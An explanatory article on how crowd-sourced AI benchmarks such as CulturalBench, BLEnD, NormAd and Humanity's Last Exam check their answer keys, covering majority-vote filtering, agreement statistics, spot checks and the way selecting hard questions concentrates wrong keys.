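# Verifying the Final Questions of Crowd-Sourced Evaluation Sets: Consensus Filtering and Its Coverage Costs

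## What is in a crowd-sourced evaluation set, and what can be checked?

An evaluation set, more often called a benchmark, is a fixed collection of questions with recorded answers that researchers use to score AI models. Every model answers the same questions, and a program scores it by the share of its answers that match the recorded ones. Developers quote these scores when they release a model. Regulators have begun to rely on them too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act.

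Evaluation questions come from several sources, and many sets mix them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 43.3% included questions written by hand for the purpose, 42.6% reused material from older benchmarks and 31.2% included questions generated by a language model. The builders of a crowd-sourced set pay or recruit a large pool of outsiders, usually called annotators, to write questions, answer them, or both, often through an online platform. Annotators bring variety and local knowledge that a small research team lacks, but they also make mistakes. Eriksson and colleagues collected complaints about crowd-sourced material, including noise, bias and a lack of specialist knowledge.

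### One question, from idea to score

Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built *CulturalBench*, a set of 1,696 questions on everyday culture in 45 countries and regions. They explain the process with the example "Singaporeans use tissue packets to reserve seats." Getting from that sentence to a model's score takes about six steps, and someone could check something at each one.

Each item starts with an annotator describing a habit from memory. The instructions asked annotators to think of habits that would surprise someone from the United States and to describe one in a sentence or two. At this stage, a builder can check whether the annotator knows the place described, such as Singapore, and whether the claim is true.

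A language model then turned the sentence into a question, "What do Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats?", with four options that included tissue and a book. By design, one option fits the culture in question and the other three would suit some other culture better. Each wrong option is therefore a new claim, generated by the language model, that Singaporeans do not usually use that item to reserve seats. The annotator could review and edit the draft, but this was a check by the same person who had the original idea.

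Next the annotator tried the question on an AI model, saw which option it picked and how confidently, and reworded the question to make it harder. The platform suggested adding a "not", swapping in a near-synonym, or changing "often" to "sometimes". This step tests difficulty but doesn't check whether the answer is correct. It can even introduce errors, since a small change in wording can change which answer is right. For example, perhaps few Singaporeans usually reserve a seat with a book, but some may well do it sometimes.

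The researchers then read through more than 3,600 questions and removed those unrelated to any region, which left just over 3,000. After that, five people from each region answered the questions, and a question was kept if at least four of the five chose the same option. That option was recorded as the correct answer, or answer key, and the builders mark the models against it.

Scoring is the last step. The model is instructed to output only A, B, C or D, and a program compares the letter with the key. Bean and colleagues found exact matching in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, at least as part of the scoring. Little can go wrong in matching single letters, but free-form answers are harder to score, as Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* when they had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. One automatic grader gave zero to a model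 that wrote the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), because the key had the equivalent expression √6P/18. The auditors called this a grader error, as distinct from a benchmark error, where the question or its key is at fault. Checking the questions can remove only benchmark errors.

A final question is a question with the exact wording, options and answer key that models will face. An intermediate check is any quality check on the raw material, the annotators or the drafts before the final question exists, such as the researchers' read-through for relevance. Verified question coverage is the share of a set's final questions that people have checked in their final form. Chiu and colleagues put it at 18.5% for NormAd, an earlier set on social norms (480 of about 2,600 questions), and at 100% for their own set.

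That 100% does not hold for the multiple-choice version if "final form" is read strictly. More than one option won enough votes on 142 of the 1,696 questions, and the builders then rewrote those questions for this version so that a model picks among combinations such as "tissue and book". The five annotators voted before the rewriting, so strict coverage is 1,554 of 1,696 questions, or about 92%. Coverage also doesn't measure how thorough the checking was. FORK, a set of 184 questions on food customs, reaches 100% in the same comparison with two annotators instead of five.

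### What a faulty key does to a score

Wrong answer keys cap the score of a perfect model. If 8 keys in a set of 100 are wrong, a model that knows every right answer scores 92, and a model that scores 93 must have matched at least one of the errors. After Ansari and colleagues dropped flawed questions and corrected the grading in the physics audit, GPT-5.6-Sol's measured accuracy on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written academic questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The two figures cover different sets of questions, so the gain does not come purely from repairs. The cap also matters more as models improve, because the questions that strong models still miss are more likely to be faulty. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found wrong labels on 61% of the images that all of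 them missed, compared with 11.1% overall.

Faulty keys can also reorder close competitors. *SALUS* (2026), an audit of test sets for turning plain-language requests into database queries, shows that in a set of N questions, correcting one flawed item moves a system's score by at most 1/N and the gap between two systems by at most 2/N. In the audit's 1,534-question set, one correction can therefore change the gap by at most 0.13 percentage points. Correcting fifteen faulty items, about 1% of the set, could shift the gap by nearly two points if every correction favoured the same system.

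Real errors are seldom so one-sided, and whole rankings tend to change less than in the worst case. When Guo rescored models on part of a hard image benchmark with corrected labels, none of the top ten moved more than two places. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that removing mislabelled images left one standard ranking of 34 image models unchanged, but that correcting the labels drastically changed the models' order on the mislabelled images alone. Small shifts can still change which model leads. On UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6-Sol by 86.5% to 83.0% before the physicists' audit and trailed it by 90.9% to 92.1% afterwards. That reversal deserves some suspicion because the auditors looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had missed, which gave it more to gain.

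Poor wording may matter as well as wrong answer keys. According to *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), a review of automated question checking, an audit of twelve multiple-choice benchmarks found that removing badly written questions changed model rankings more than removing questions at random. The review cautions that bad writing may not be the cause, because the remaining questions may also differ in subject and difficulty.

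### Three kinds of content

How one checks a key depends on what would make it true.

Anyone can look up or compute the answers to some questions, such as school arithmetic problems. This is also true of some questions about culture. CulturalBench includes a question about the alternatives to military service in South Korea, whose answer a reader could check against the relevant law. These answers are easy to check, but errors can spread if nobody does. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces errors in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, into later benchmarks whose builders had assumed the original answers were correct.

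Other answers are definitely right or wrong, but few people have the expertise to check them. CritPt, one of the six physics sets, consists of research-level problems from across the field. Ansari and colleagues could review only 56 of the 70 challenges they had planned to cover because they lacked reviewers in the right subfields. Qualified reviewers can also disagree with each other. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement, that experts do so when reading medical images.

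Other answers depend on what a group of people does or thinks. Nobody can derive what Singaporeans put on a table to reserve it, for example. The answer key is a claim about a population, and members of that population are best placed to confirm it, so Chiu and colleagues recruited annotators by nationality and by where they had lived before the age of 18. This expertise comes from living somewhere, and it can be as scarce as a physics doctorate. The platform they used had fewer than 30 active annotators from Bangladesh. Five such people are also a small sample of a country, so their agreement is some evidence about the custom, but much weaker evidence than a survey would provide.

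It matters which insiders a builder asks. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites work in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. Both groups could read the words, but they differed in what they knew about the people who used them.

Some questions that sound like they are about custom can be checked against data. For example, official marriage statistics bear directly on "At what age do people commonly get married in German culture?" CulturalBench's annotators were told not to search online, so the vote on that question recorded five people's beliefs about something those statistics already measure.

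### Why annotators disagree

If three annotators choose "tissue" and two choose "book", the split could have at least three causes, and the tally would be the same under each.

Some errors come from carelessness, as when someone clicks the wrong box, misreads the instructions or hurries to finish a paid task. Xu and Jurgens report a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Not all of that inconsistency is carelessness, since a person may waver over an unclear question, but it limits how far a single vote can be trusted.

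Another is a faulty question. A CritPt problem required the ground-state energy of a model of a magnetic material, to three decimals, without stating which of two conventions applied. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so two careful physicists could give different answers, each correct under the convention they assumed. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* lists similar faults, such as duplicate answer options. Fixing such a fault requires rewording the question rather than adding voters.

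The remaining cause of disagreement is that informed people really do differ. In Singapore, a student might reserve a library desk with a book and an office worker might reserve a lunch table with tissues, and both could describe the local custom truthfully. A question that divides people in this way is a contested question, and they would still disagree if it were carefully worded and they voted carefully. Evidence suggests that such differences are stable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed labels for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another, and found that particular pairs of annotators consistently agreed or consistently diverged, which random slips would not produce.

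Vote counts alone cannot distinguish these causes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 inference items and give a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same annotators judged every label and reason, including their own, without names attached. One item paired the statement that a newspaper insert might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents" with the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator had said that the claim followed from the statement and another that the statement contradicted it, but both rejected their own answers on review. The other two had said that the statement did not settle whether the claim was true, and they kept that answer.

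Across the 500 items, the annotators upheld 1,712 of their 1,933 original labels. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the labels that annotators had rejected as their own mistakes were removed, and to 0.69 when only labels accepted by most of the other annotators were kept. A good part of the apparent disagreement was therefore error. An average of 1.28 labels per item still remained under the stricter test. The items were chosen because people were already known to disagree about them, so these proportions will not carry over to an ordinary set.

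They probably vary a great deal by task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a study of two collections of human preferences between AI answers. The study found disagreement in over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due purely to error.

### Agreement and kappa

Builders usually report disagreement as a single number for the whole set. In the invented example below, five annotators answer four questions, each with options A to D. The last column shows how many of the ten possible pairs of annotators chose the same option.

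| Question | A | B | C | D | Agreeing pairs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Raw agreement is the share of pairs that match: 21 of 40, or 0.525. Some of those matches would occur even if everyone guessed. Kappa, a family of statistics that James sets out, subtracts that part:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

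For more than two annotators, the usual version is Fleiss' kappa, which estimates chance agreement from how often each option is chosen overall. Here A has 8 of the 20 votes, B and C have 5 each, and D has 2, so two votes drawn at random would match with probability 0.40² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.10² = 0.295. With observed agreement of 0.525, kappa is (0.525 − 0.295) / (1 − 0.295), or about 0.33.

The correction for chance has a weakness with multiple-choice questions because it depends on how the options are ordered. Suppose the builder reorders the options so that the most popular answer is always A. The annotators' chosen answers are the same, so raw agreement is still 0.525, but A now holds 14 of the 20 votes, chance agreement rises to 0.535 and kappa drops to −0.02. This is a form of the kappa paradox, in which kappa is low despite respectable raw agreement because one category dominates.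 James describes an older coefficient, Bennett's S, that assumes every option is equally likely. It gives 0.37 for both arrangements and suits shuffled options better. When a multiple-choice set reports kappa, it helps to check the raw agreement too.

A set-wide figure is also little help in judging any one question. The 0.525 is calculated from both a unanimous vote and a near-random scatter, so a builder deciding which questions to keep needs the rows of the table. Even a unanimous row shows only that the annotators were consistent. James warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that a uniform group of experts may agree because they share a bias. If all five annotators for question 1 had absorbed the same stereotype about their own country, the row would still be 5, 0, 0, 0.

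## Why do checks made during collection let bad questions through?

Builders check early because one careless annotator can spoil hundreds of questions before anyone reads them, and because a false claim about a custom is easier to throw out while it is still a single sentence. Chiu and colleagues note that the builders of earlier cultural sets usually checked during collection, for example by asking whether text scraped from the web was relevant or whether a custom was common. Faulty questions still reach the finished sets. Sometimes a question changes after someone has checked it, sometimes the checker sees only a sample, and sometimes the builders select questions in a way that favours those with wrong answer keys.

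### The question changes after the check

Chiu and colleagues compared CulturalBench with several other cultural sets, including *BLEnD*, *NormAd* and *CVQA*, by verified question coverage. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains questions and answers about everyday life in 16 countries and regions. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) contains short scenes about etiquette in 75 countries, written by a language model, each with a question about whether a character behaved acceptably. *CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) contains questions about pictures and covers 30 countries and 31 languages.

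| Set | Final questions verified, according to Chiu and colleagues | People per question |
|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | 0 of 500 | 5 |
| NormAd | 480 of about 2,600 | 2 |
| CVQA | 10,374 of 10,374 | 2, including the question's author |

These figures come from a team with a competing set, so it is worth comparing them with what the other builders did.

BLEnD's 500 items are question templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" Myung and colleagues asked five people from every country or region to answer each template. Each person could give up to three short answers, and the team collected a new response whenever someone did not know the answer. One or two local reviewers then removed answers that made no sense and merged those that meant the same thing.

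In the short-answer version of BLEnD, models get these same questions, and a program marks a model's answer correct if it matches any annotator's answer. Zero coverage seems too harsh here because five local people answered each question, as many as in CulturalBench, and their answers form the answer key. But one person's unusual answer counts as much as an answer all five gave.

In the multiple-choice version, the key is the answer that most annotators gave, and the three wrong options are answers that people in other countries gave to the same question. Myung and colleagues do not report showing the finished four-option questions to anyone local. The annotators had said which snacks were common in their own country, but nobody had asked them whether the snacks used as wrong options were uncommon there. Even if the builders excluded every snack that a local annotator had named, five people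 giving three answers each can name at most fifteen, so a common snack could still appear as a wrong option.

The risk is greatest where two places resemble each other. Myung and colleagues found the most overlap in answers between Indonesia and its province West Java, between the United States and the United Kingdom, and between Spain and Mexico. If a question about West Java uses an Indonesian answer as a wrong option, that answer could easily be true of West Java as well, which would give the question two right answers.

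The keys are also weaker than the number of annotators suggests. Across the short-answer questions, the most popular answer received an average of 3.16 out of five votes. For the multiple-choice version, the builders dropped questions on which every answer had a single vote, but two votes could still settle a key, whereas CulturalBench required four. A weak key can affect many questions because the builders combined each correct answer with different sets of wrong options. They made 2,135 multiple-choice questions about holidays and leisure in Iran from at most 92 templates, an average of at least 23 per template.

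These faults may not matter much for comparisons between countries. Models' average scores by country on the multiple-choice questions had a correlation of 0.98 with their scores on the English short-answer questions, so the borrowed options do not seem to have changed the overall pattern. The correlation is weaker evidence that the answer keys are correct, because both versions rely on the same annotators' answers and would share any mistakes in them.

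NormAd took its norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on community interviews, and used a language model to write scenes that test them. In one scene, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show he enjoyed the meal. The rule for Egypt is that guests should leave a little food to signify abundance, so the correct answer is that Michael did not behave acceptably. GPT-4 then checked over three rounds that the scenes fitted their rules and answers, and two further automatic checks removed 93 items, leaving 2,633.

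The 480 questions that Chiu and colleagues counted come from a test of human performance. Two Indian graduate students read each scene with its rule and judged the behaviour, and their answers matched the key 95.6% of the time. This tests whether the scene, rule and key fit together, so we can reasonably call it verification. But the comparison leaves out another check, in which three crowdworkers reviewed each of 300 items and judged, among other things, whether the key was right. If the two samples did not overlap, people checked 780 questions, or about 30% of the set. Rao and colleagues used both checks to describe the quality of the set and do not report removing the items that failed.

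The students' check was also generous because they could see the rule. Anyone shown the Egyptian rule can mark Michael down without knowing anything about Egypt, so the students' answers are little evidence that the key is right about the country. Models are tested on each scene in three versions: with the rule, with a broad value and the name of the country, or with the country alone. To check the version with a value and a country, Rao and colleagues recruited three graduate students each from India, China and South Korea, and gave them 12 questions per country. The majority answer matched the key on 91.6% of these. That is a good result, but it covers 36 questions, or 1.4% of the set, and three of the 75 countries. The paper describes no separate human test of the version with the country alone, on which the best models scored only 51% to 56%. Some of the answers marked wrong could be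 due to keys that people from those countries would reject.

CVQA's checks covered every question, but according to Chiu and colleagues, one of the two people who verified each question was its author. An author who submits a question already thinks it is sound, so each question had only one fresh reader.

Even with these corrections, CulturalBench does better on this measure than BLEnD's multiple-choice version and NormAd, because people from each region judged most of its questions in their final form.

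### A spot check passes mediocre work

Reading everything is expensive, so builders often read a sample of each annotator's work and use it to judge the rest. Suppose a builder inspects ten questions from each batch and sends the batch back if two or more are wrong. The batch passes if the inspector finds no errors or one error. If a share *p* of the annotator's questions are wrong, the errors fall at random and the inspector spots every one in the sample, the chance of passing is

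(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹

| Annotator's error rate | Chance that a batch passes |
|---|---|
| 2% | 98% |
| 5% | 91% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 50% | 1% |

The check reliably stops an annotator who gets half the questions wrong, but it often passes one who gets a tenth wrong. An annotator who gets a fifth wrong has a better than one-in-three chance of passing. If that annotator responds to a rejection by submitting new questions of the same quality, the chance of passing within two attempts is 61%.

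Discarding the batches that fail inspection may lower the error rate of the whole set only slightly. Suppose three annotators write equally large batches and have error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. Before any check, 11.7% of their questions are wrong. If the builder discards the batches that fail, the error rate falls to about 9.6% on average, before any fixes by the inspector, but the builder loses about a third of the work.

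A bigger sample helps catch the worst annotators. If the builder reads 50 questions, five times as many as before, and allows up to five errors, an annotator with a 20% error rate passes only about 5% of the time. But an annotator with a 10% error rate still passes 62% of the time, because that annotator averages five errors in 50 questions, which is within the limit.

Checking every question after the writing stage addresses this problem directly. *RoMQA* (Zhong, Shi and colleagues, 2022) started with combinations of facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Paid crowdworkers turned each combination into a natural question. For pianists born in Paris, the question might be "Who was a pianist born in Paris?" Two more annotators then checked each question against the original combination, and the builders kept only the questions that both agreed were a match, discarding 11%.

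Some of those 11% were probably fine, since one mistaken objection was enough to remove a question. But the figure roughly indicates how much questionable wording a builder might let in by relying on samples alone. It is close to the 10% error rate that would pass the earlier spot check about three times in four.

Even in this full check, the two annotators only compared the question with the combination of facts. They could catch a writer who had dropped "born in Paris", but they did not check the list of answers, which came from the database. RoMQA also includes questions with exclusions, such as classical pianists who were not born in Paris. If the database lacks the birthplace of a pianist who was born in Paris, that pianist could end up on the list, and the answer key would be wrong even though the question was worded correctly.

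Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues (2022) concentrated on the answers in *QAMPARI*, another set with long answer lists. They generated questions from Wikidata and Wikipedia tables, then asked crowdworkers to check each answer against the relevant Wikipedia pages. They expected nearly all the answers to be right, which makes careless checkers hard to spot, because someone who clicked "correct" every time without reading would usually be right.

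Amouyal and colleagues planted wrong answers in 10% of cases and rejected workers who failed to identify them. They also rechecked 5% of the answers that workers had marked correct and all the answers marked incorrect. Twenty-four people judged 30,259 answers and confirmed 96.6% of them.

The planted answers probably did much more than the 5% recheck to expose careless workers. Suppose a worker marks 1,000 genuine answers correct without reading them, and 3.4% are in fact wrong. A 5% recheck would cover 50 of those answers and contain fewer than two errors on average, with about an 18% chance of containing none. If the builders had mixed in 100 planted errors, the same worker would have missed all 100, and the builders could have detected every miss because they already knew those answers were wrong.

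Catching planted errors shows only that a worker can spot similar errors. A worker who catches an absurd substitute may still miss a plausible mistake. Checking answers one at a time also cannot reveal answers missing from the list. Amouyal and colleagues recognised that Wikipedia might support further correct answers and added some by hand for part of the set.

QAMPARI's question wording was checked less completely than its answers. The automatically generated questions were stilted, so workers rephrased all 2,000 questions in the development and test sets, which are used for evaluation. The builders then checked a random half of each worker's rephrased questions. They do not report checking the other half, so up to about 1,000 evaluation questions may have well-checked answers but wording that only the worker who wrote it had approved.

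### Selecting hard questions selects wrong keys

Many builders try draft questions on existing models and keep the ones the models get wrong, because a question that every model answers correctly cannot separate good models from better ones. But a model can appear to fail either because the question is too hard for it or because the answer key is wrong, so easy questions with wrong keys can pass this check.

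For *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), a prominent example, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) invited specialists to write questions at the edge of their fields and tested the submissions on leading models. They logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models got about 13,000 questions wrong, and these went to expert reviewers. The finished public set has 2,500 questions.

The reviewers' instructions called for precise questions with one objectively correct answer. But reviewers did not have to verify the full accuracy of a writer's rationale, the explanation submitted with the answer, if this would take more than five minutes. The rule is understandable, because five minutes on each of 13,000 questions comes to nearly 1,100 hours for a single reading, and an hour on each would come to 13,000. But it lets reviewers skip a full check on the questions that are slowest to verify, and an exam meant to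 be too hard for the best models is likely to contain many of them.

The selection effect can be strong. Suppose writers submit 100 questions, five of which have wrong keys. All five survive the test because no model gives the incorrect answer listed in the key. The models answer 20% of the 95 sound questions incorrectly, so 19 of those survive. Five of the remaining 24 questions, or about 21%, have wrong keys. The share rose from 5% because the test removed most of the sound questions and none of the bad ones.

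To bring the error rate back down to the original 5%, the reviewers would have to catch four of the five wrong keys and pass every sound question. If they caught only half of the wrong keys, about 12% of the remaining questions would still have one. The problem grows as models improve. If stronger models fail only 5% of the sound questions, fewer than five sound questions are kept alongside the five with wrong keys, so more than half of the remaining questions have wrong keys.

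The assumption that wrong keys always survive is slightly too strong. A model sometimes makes the same mistake as the question's writer, and it can pick the wrong key by luck on a multiple-choice question. Its answer then appears correct, and the builders reject the question as too easy. But this has little effect on the result. If only 90% of the questions with wrong keys survive, they still make up 19% of the remaining questions. Guo's image study found a similar concentration of wrong labels among the images that every classifier missed, without any deliberate selection.

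An evaluation set can end up with many doubtful answer keys even when most of its writers are careful. Phan and colleagues estimate an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for HLE's public set. If the same share of the 13,000 questions that stumped the models had wrong keys, about 2,000 keys would be wrong, which is less than 3% of the 70,000 attempts. This is a rough calculation, since disagreement is not the same as error and later reviews changed the mix of questions.

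#### The FutureHouse audit

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited HLE's chemistry and biology questions after becoming suspicious when it tried its own tools on them. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the auditors combined human review with AI-backed analysis and later released a smaller, vetted set of questions. They estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only questions in these subjects.

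One question the auditors criticised asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The keyed answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms. The auditors objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists doubt it behaves like a noble gas, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that answered with a naturally occurring gas such as radon would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question get into the evaluation set.

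Another question asked how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after it is opened in a sterile environment, and the listed answer was one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the relevant American standard as applying the one-hour limit to vials and saying that ampoules should be used immediately. To settle this, a reviewer would have to find the right part of the standard and notice the distinction between vials and ampoules, which could easily take more than five minutes.

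FutureHouse blamed the incentive to stump the models, which it thought had encouraged trick questions that confused both writers and reviewers. That explanation fits the examples, but the audit did not test it. A direct test would compare the error rates of submissions that stumped the models and submissions that did not.

Phan and colleagues responded by revising their paper and doing their own review. They found lower rates, but the figures cover different questions and measure different things.

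| Estimate | Questions covered | What counts against a question |
|---|---|---|
| 29% (FutureHouse) | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research directly contradicts the answer |
| About 18% (Phan and colleagues) | A subset from biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree with the answer, and one dissenter is not enough |
| 25% (Phan and colleagues) | The same subset | At least one expert disagrees |
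| 15.4% (Phan and colleagues) | The public set | Experts disagree with the answer |

The two teams disagree less about the questions than their headline figures suggest, because much of the gap comes from how many experts must object before a question counts as doubtful. When Phan and colleagues required only one objection, which they considered close to FutureHouse's method, their estimate rose from 18% to 25%. The remaining four-point gap is about the size of FutureHouse's margin of error, and it could also come from the addition of health questions or the different standards of evidence.

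None of the four figures is a direct count of wrong answer keys. A published paper can contradict a correct answer, and a reviewer who objects can be mistaken, so flagging every question that draws a single objection will flag some good ones. Requiring more objections can miss an error that only one reviewer knows enough to see.

Phan and colleagues also argued that this much disagreement is normal in difficult, expert-level sets, and pointed out that physicians often disagree about complex health questions. That is a reasonable defence of the people who wrote and reviewed the exam, but a weaker one of the questions, since the instructions called for a single objectively correct answer. A question that still divides informed experts falls short of that standard even if its answer key turns out to be defensible.

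The 15.4% estimate is more relevant to the exam as a whole, because FutureHouse audited only two subjects and its results don't support applying the 29% to mathematics or history.

CulturalBench's annotators also revised their questions to make a model answer incorrectly, so the same selection effect probably applied to its drafts. But its five-person vote came afterwards and covered every remaining question, which gave the builders a chance to remove the wrong answer keys that the earlier step had tended to keep.

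### What early checks do well

The same spot check that passes mediocre annotators can remove careless ones with little reading. With batches of 100 questions, the builder reads a tenth of the work and stops 99% of the batches from someone who gets half the questions wrong. If the builder found that person after twenty batches instead of one, they would already have paid for 2,000 questions, and other people might have spent time checking them.

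Automatic checks can be even cheaper. Before QAMPARI's crowdworkers saw any answers, Amouyal and colleagues used a language model to test whether sentences from Wikipedia supported them. Searching for both names in a fact can return sentences that don't support it. For example, most mentions of Steven Spielberg on the page for *The Goonies* do not concern his part in the screenplay. The team's manual analysis showed that the filter removed 70% of the false matches but also 7.5% of the correct ones. It would be a poor final check because it leaves nearly a third of the false matches, but it worked well as a first pass over more than a million possible questions, and the crowdworkers could then confirm nearly everything they saw.

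Early checks also save the time of scarce experts. HLE tested questions on models first, which kept about 57,000 of the 70,000 attempts from its expert reviewers. This filtering made wrong answer keys more common among the questions that did reach them, but no panel of specialists could have read every attempt with much care.

Finally, problems are easier to repair while the annotators are still at work. BLEnD let annotators say that they did not know an answer, and its builders then collected another response. This happened about once per question on average, and nearly twice per question in Northern Nigeria. If those annotators had felt obliged to guess, their guesses would have gone into the answer key alongside informed answers, and a later reviewer could hardly have told them apart.

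## How does a majority-vote filter work in practice?

CulturalBench version 0.1, released in April 2024, had no vote and used the question writer's own answer as the key. The builders added the five-person vote for the full set later that year and kept much of the writing process, so comparing the two releases gives a fair idea of what the vote contributes.

### Version 0.1: the writer's word

*CulturalTeaming* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes one-hour workshops in which 45 people from an academic institution wrote multiple-choice questions from their own experience. The researchers split them at random into two groups. The first group wrote the questions and options themselves. The second group described a situation in a sentence, and a language model drafted the question. Both groups then tested their drafts on GPT-3.5 and reworded them to make them harder. The first group used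 a fixed list of tricks, while the second group received suggestions from GPT-4 specific to each draft.

The drafting help saved little time. First drafts took an average of 162 seconds with the model and 183 without it, and the difference was not significant. The suggestions were more useful, mainly after several rounds of revision, when writers were running out of ideas.

Revision lowered the models' accuracy on questions from the unaided group, from 61% to 50% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 49% to 38% for GPT-3.5 by the tenth revision. But the rewording may have broken some of those questions, and only each question's writer had confirmed its answer. The researchers reviewed the questions by hand, but they were checking that each one was multiple-choice and named a culture. The resulting set had 252 questions on 34 cultures.

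One question asked about unspoken etiquette at a company dinner in Korea. The keyed answer was to look away from elders while drinking. Several models instead chose holding the glass with both hands when a younger person pours. The writer considered this wrong because the custom applies only when the person pouring is older. The writer may well be right, but some Koreans might use both hands for everyone out of politeness, and version 0.1 had no step at which they could object.

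This also makes the scores hard to interpret. The nine models that Chiu and colleagues tested averaged 70% on the 16 American questions and 50% on the 80 Chinese ones. The models may have known more about the United States, or more of the Chinese keys may have been doubtful, since that category included ethnic Chinese communities in different places, whose customs can differ. One Chinese question asked what the government does when a couple has a second child. The writer explained that China has allowed second children since 2014. The key was therefore wrong before then and could become wrong again if policy changes.

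### Who gets a vote

Voters for the full set had to be nationals of the country and to have lived there before the age of 18. Nationality alone would admit someone who grew up abroad, while childhood residence alone would admit the child of foreign diplomats, who might know the country mainly through an international school. Someone who meets both conditions has probably picked up everyday customs at home, at school and from neighbours.

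These conditions are still rough. A person who left Peru at 19 and has lived in Spain for thirty years qualifies, although their knowledge may be out of date, while someone who moved to Peru at 25 and has stayed for thirty years does not. The conditions also don't require the voters to have varied backgrounds, so all five could come from the same city or religious community.

One question in version 0.1 asked what counts as vegetarian in India. It offered one definition that allowed eggs, one that excluded them, and one that also excluded root vegetables. The keyed answer was "all of the above", because different communities use different definitions. Five voters from one community might agree on a single definition and give the question a key that looks reliable but is wrong.

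### What a voter can answer

Each voter could select more than one of the four options. They could also answer that no option was correct or that they did not know the subject. The four-vote threshold applied to each option separately, so a question could have more than one correct answer.

The table applies this rule to invented vote counts for the question about reserving seats in Singapore. The other two options are an umbrella and a coin.

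| Tissue | Book | Umbrella | Coin | No correct option | No knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Kept; key is tissue |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Kept; key is tissue and book |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Kept; key is tissue |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dropped |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Dropped |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Dropped |

If voters could select only one option, a question with two true answers would look like a disputed one. Suppose all five voters think that tissues and books are equally common, and each picks one of the two at random. At least four will pick the same one only 37.5% of the time. The other 62.5% of the time, the filter drops a question on which everyone agrees. When the question survives, the answer key marks a true answer as false.

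Multiple selection fixes this when the same people accept both answers. For two options to get four votes each from five voters, at least three voters must choose both. It doesn't help when voters follow different customs. In the fourth row, three voters know only about tissues and two know only about books, so the filter removes the question even though both customs may be real.

The third row shows a weakness in the rule. Three of the five voters said that people use books, but the key leaves books out because that answer fell one vote short. Most of the local voters would therefore disagree with part of the key. How much this matters depends on how the builders ask a model the question.

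The "no correct option" answer guards against a different error, in which none of the options is right. Suppose a rewording accidentally changed "tissue" to "towel". Without that answer, voters might all pick the towel as the closest of four bad options, and the question would pass unanimously with a false key. This is a realistic risk when a language model drafts the options and writers then edit them to confuse another model.

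The "no knowledge" answer keeps guesses out of the tally. If three voters know the answer and two guess at random among the four options, there is a 44% chance that at least one guess matches the other three votes. The question would then pass with at least four votes. If the two choose "no knowledge" instead, the question gets only three votes and fails.

The filter removes questions about customs that only part of the population knows, even if nobody disputes them. It may also remove some good questions because a paid voter can choose "no knowledge" to avoid thinking. For an evaluation set, losing questions this way is probably better than letting guesses introduce wrong answer keys.

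### How many questions survive

In the first version of the CulturalBench paper, from October 2024, 1,227 of 2,486 questions passed the vote (49%). In the second version, published in 2025, 1,696 of just over 3,000 passed (about 56%). That rate falls to about 47% when measured against the roughly 3,600 questions written before the relevance check. At five votes per question, the second version required about 15,000 votes, nearly nine for every question that passed.

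The share of candidates that passed the vote rose from 49% in the first version to 56% in the second, which started with a little over 500 more candidates and ended with 469 more questions. If the builders simply added new material to the old, around nine in ten of the new questions passed, compared with about half of the earlier ones. Better writing alone seems unlikely to explain the difference. Some questions that failed the first time may have returned, since the builders gave certain local customs, including Welsh ones, a second round of voting. They may also have counted the candidates differently.

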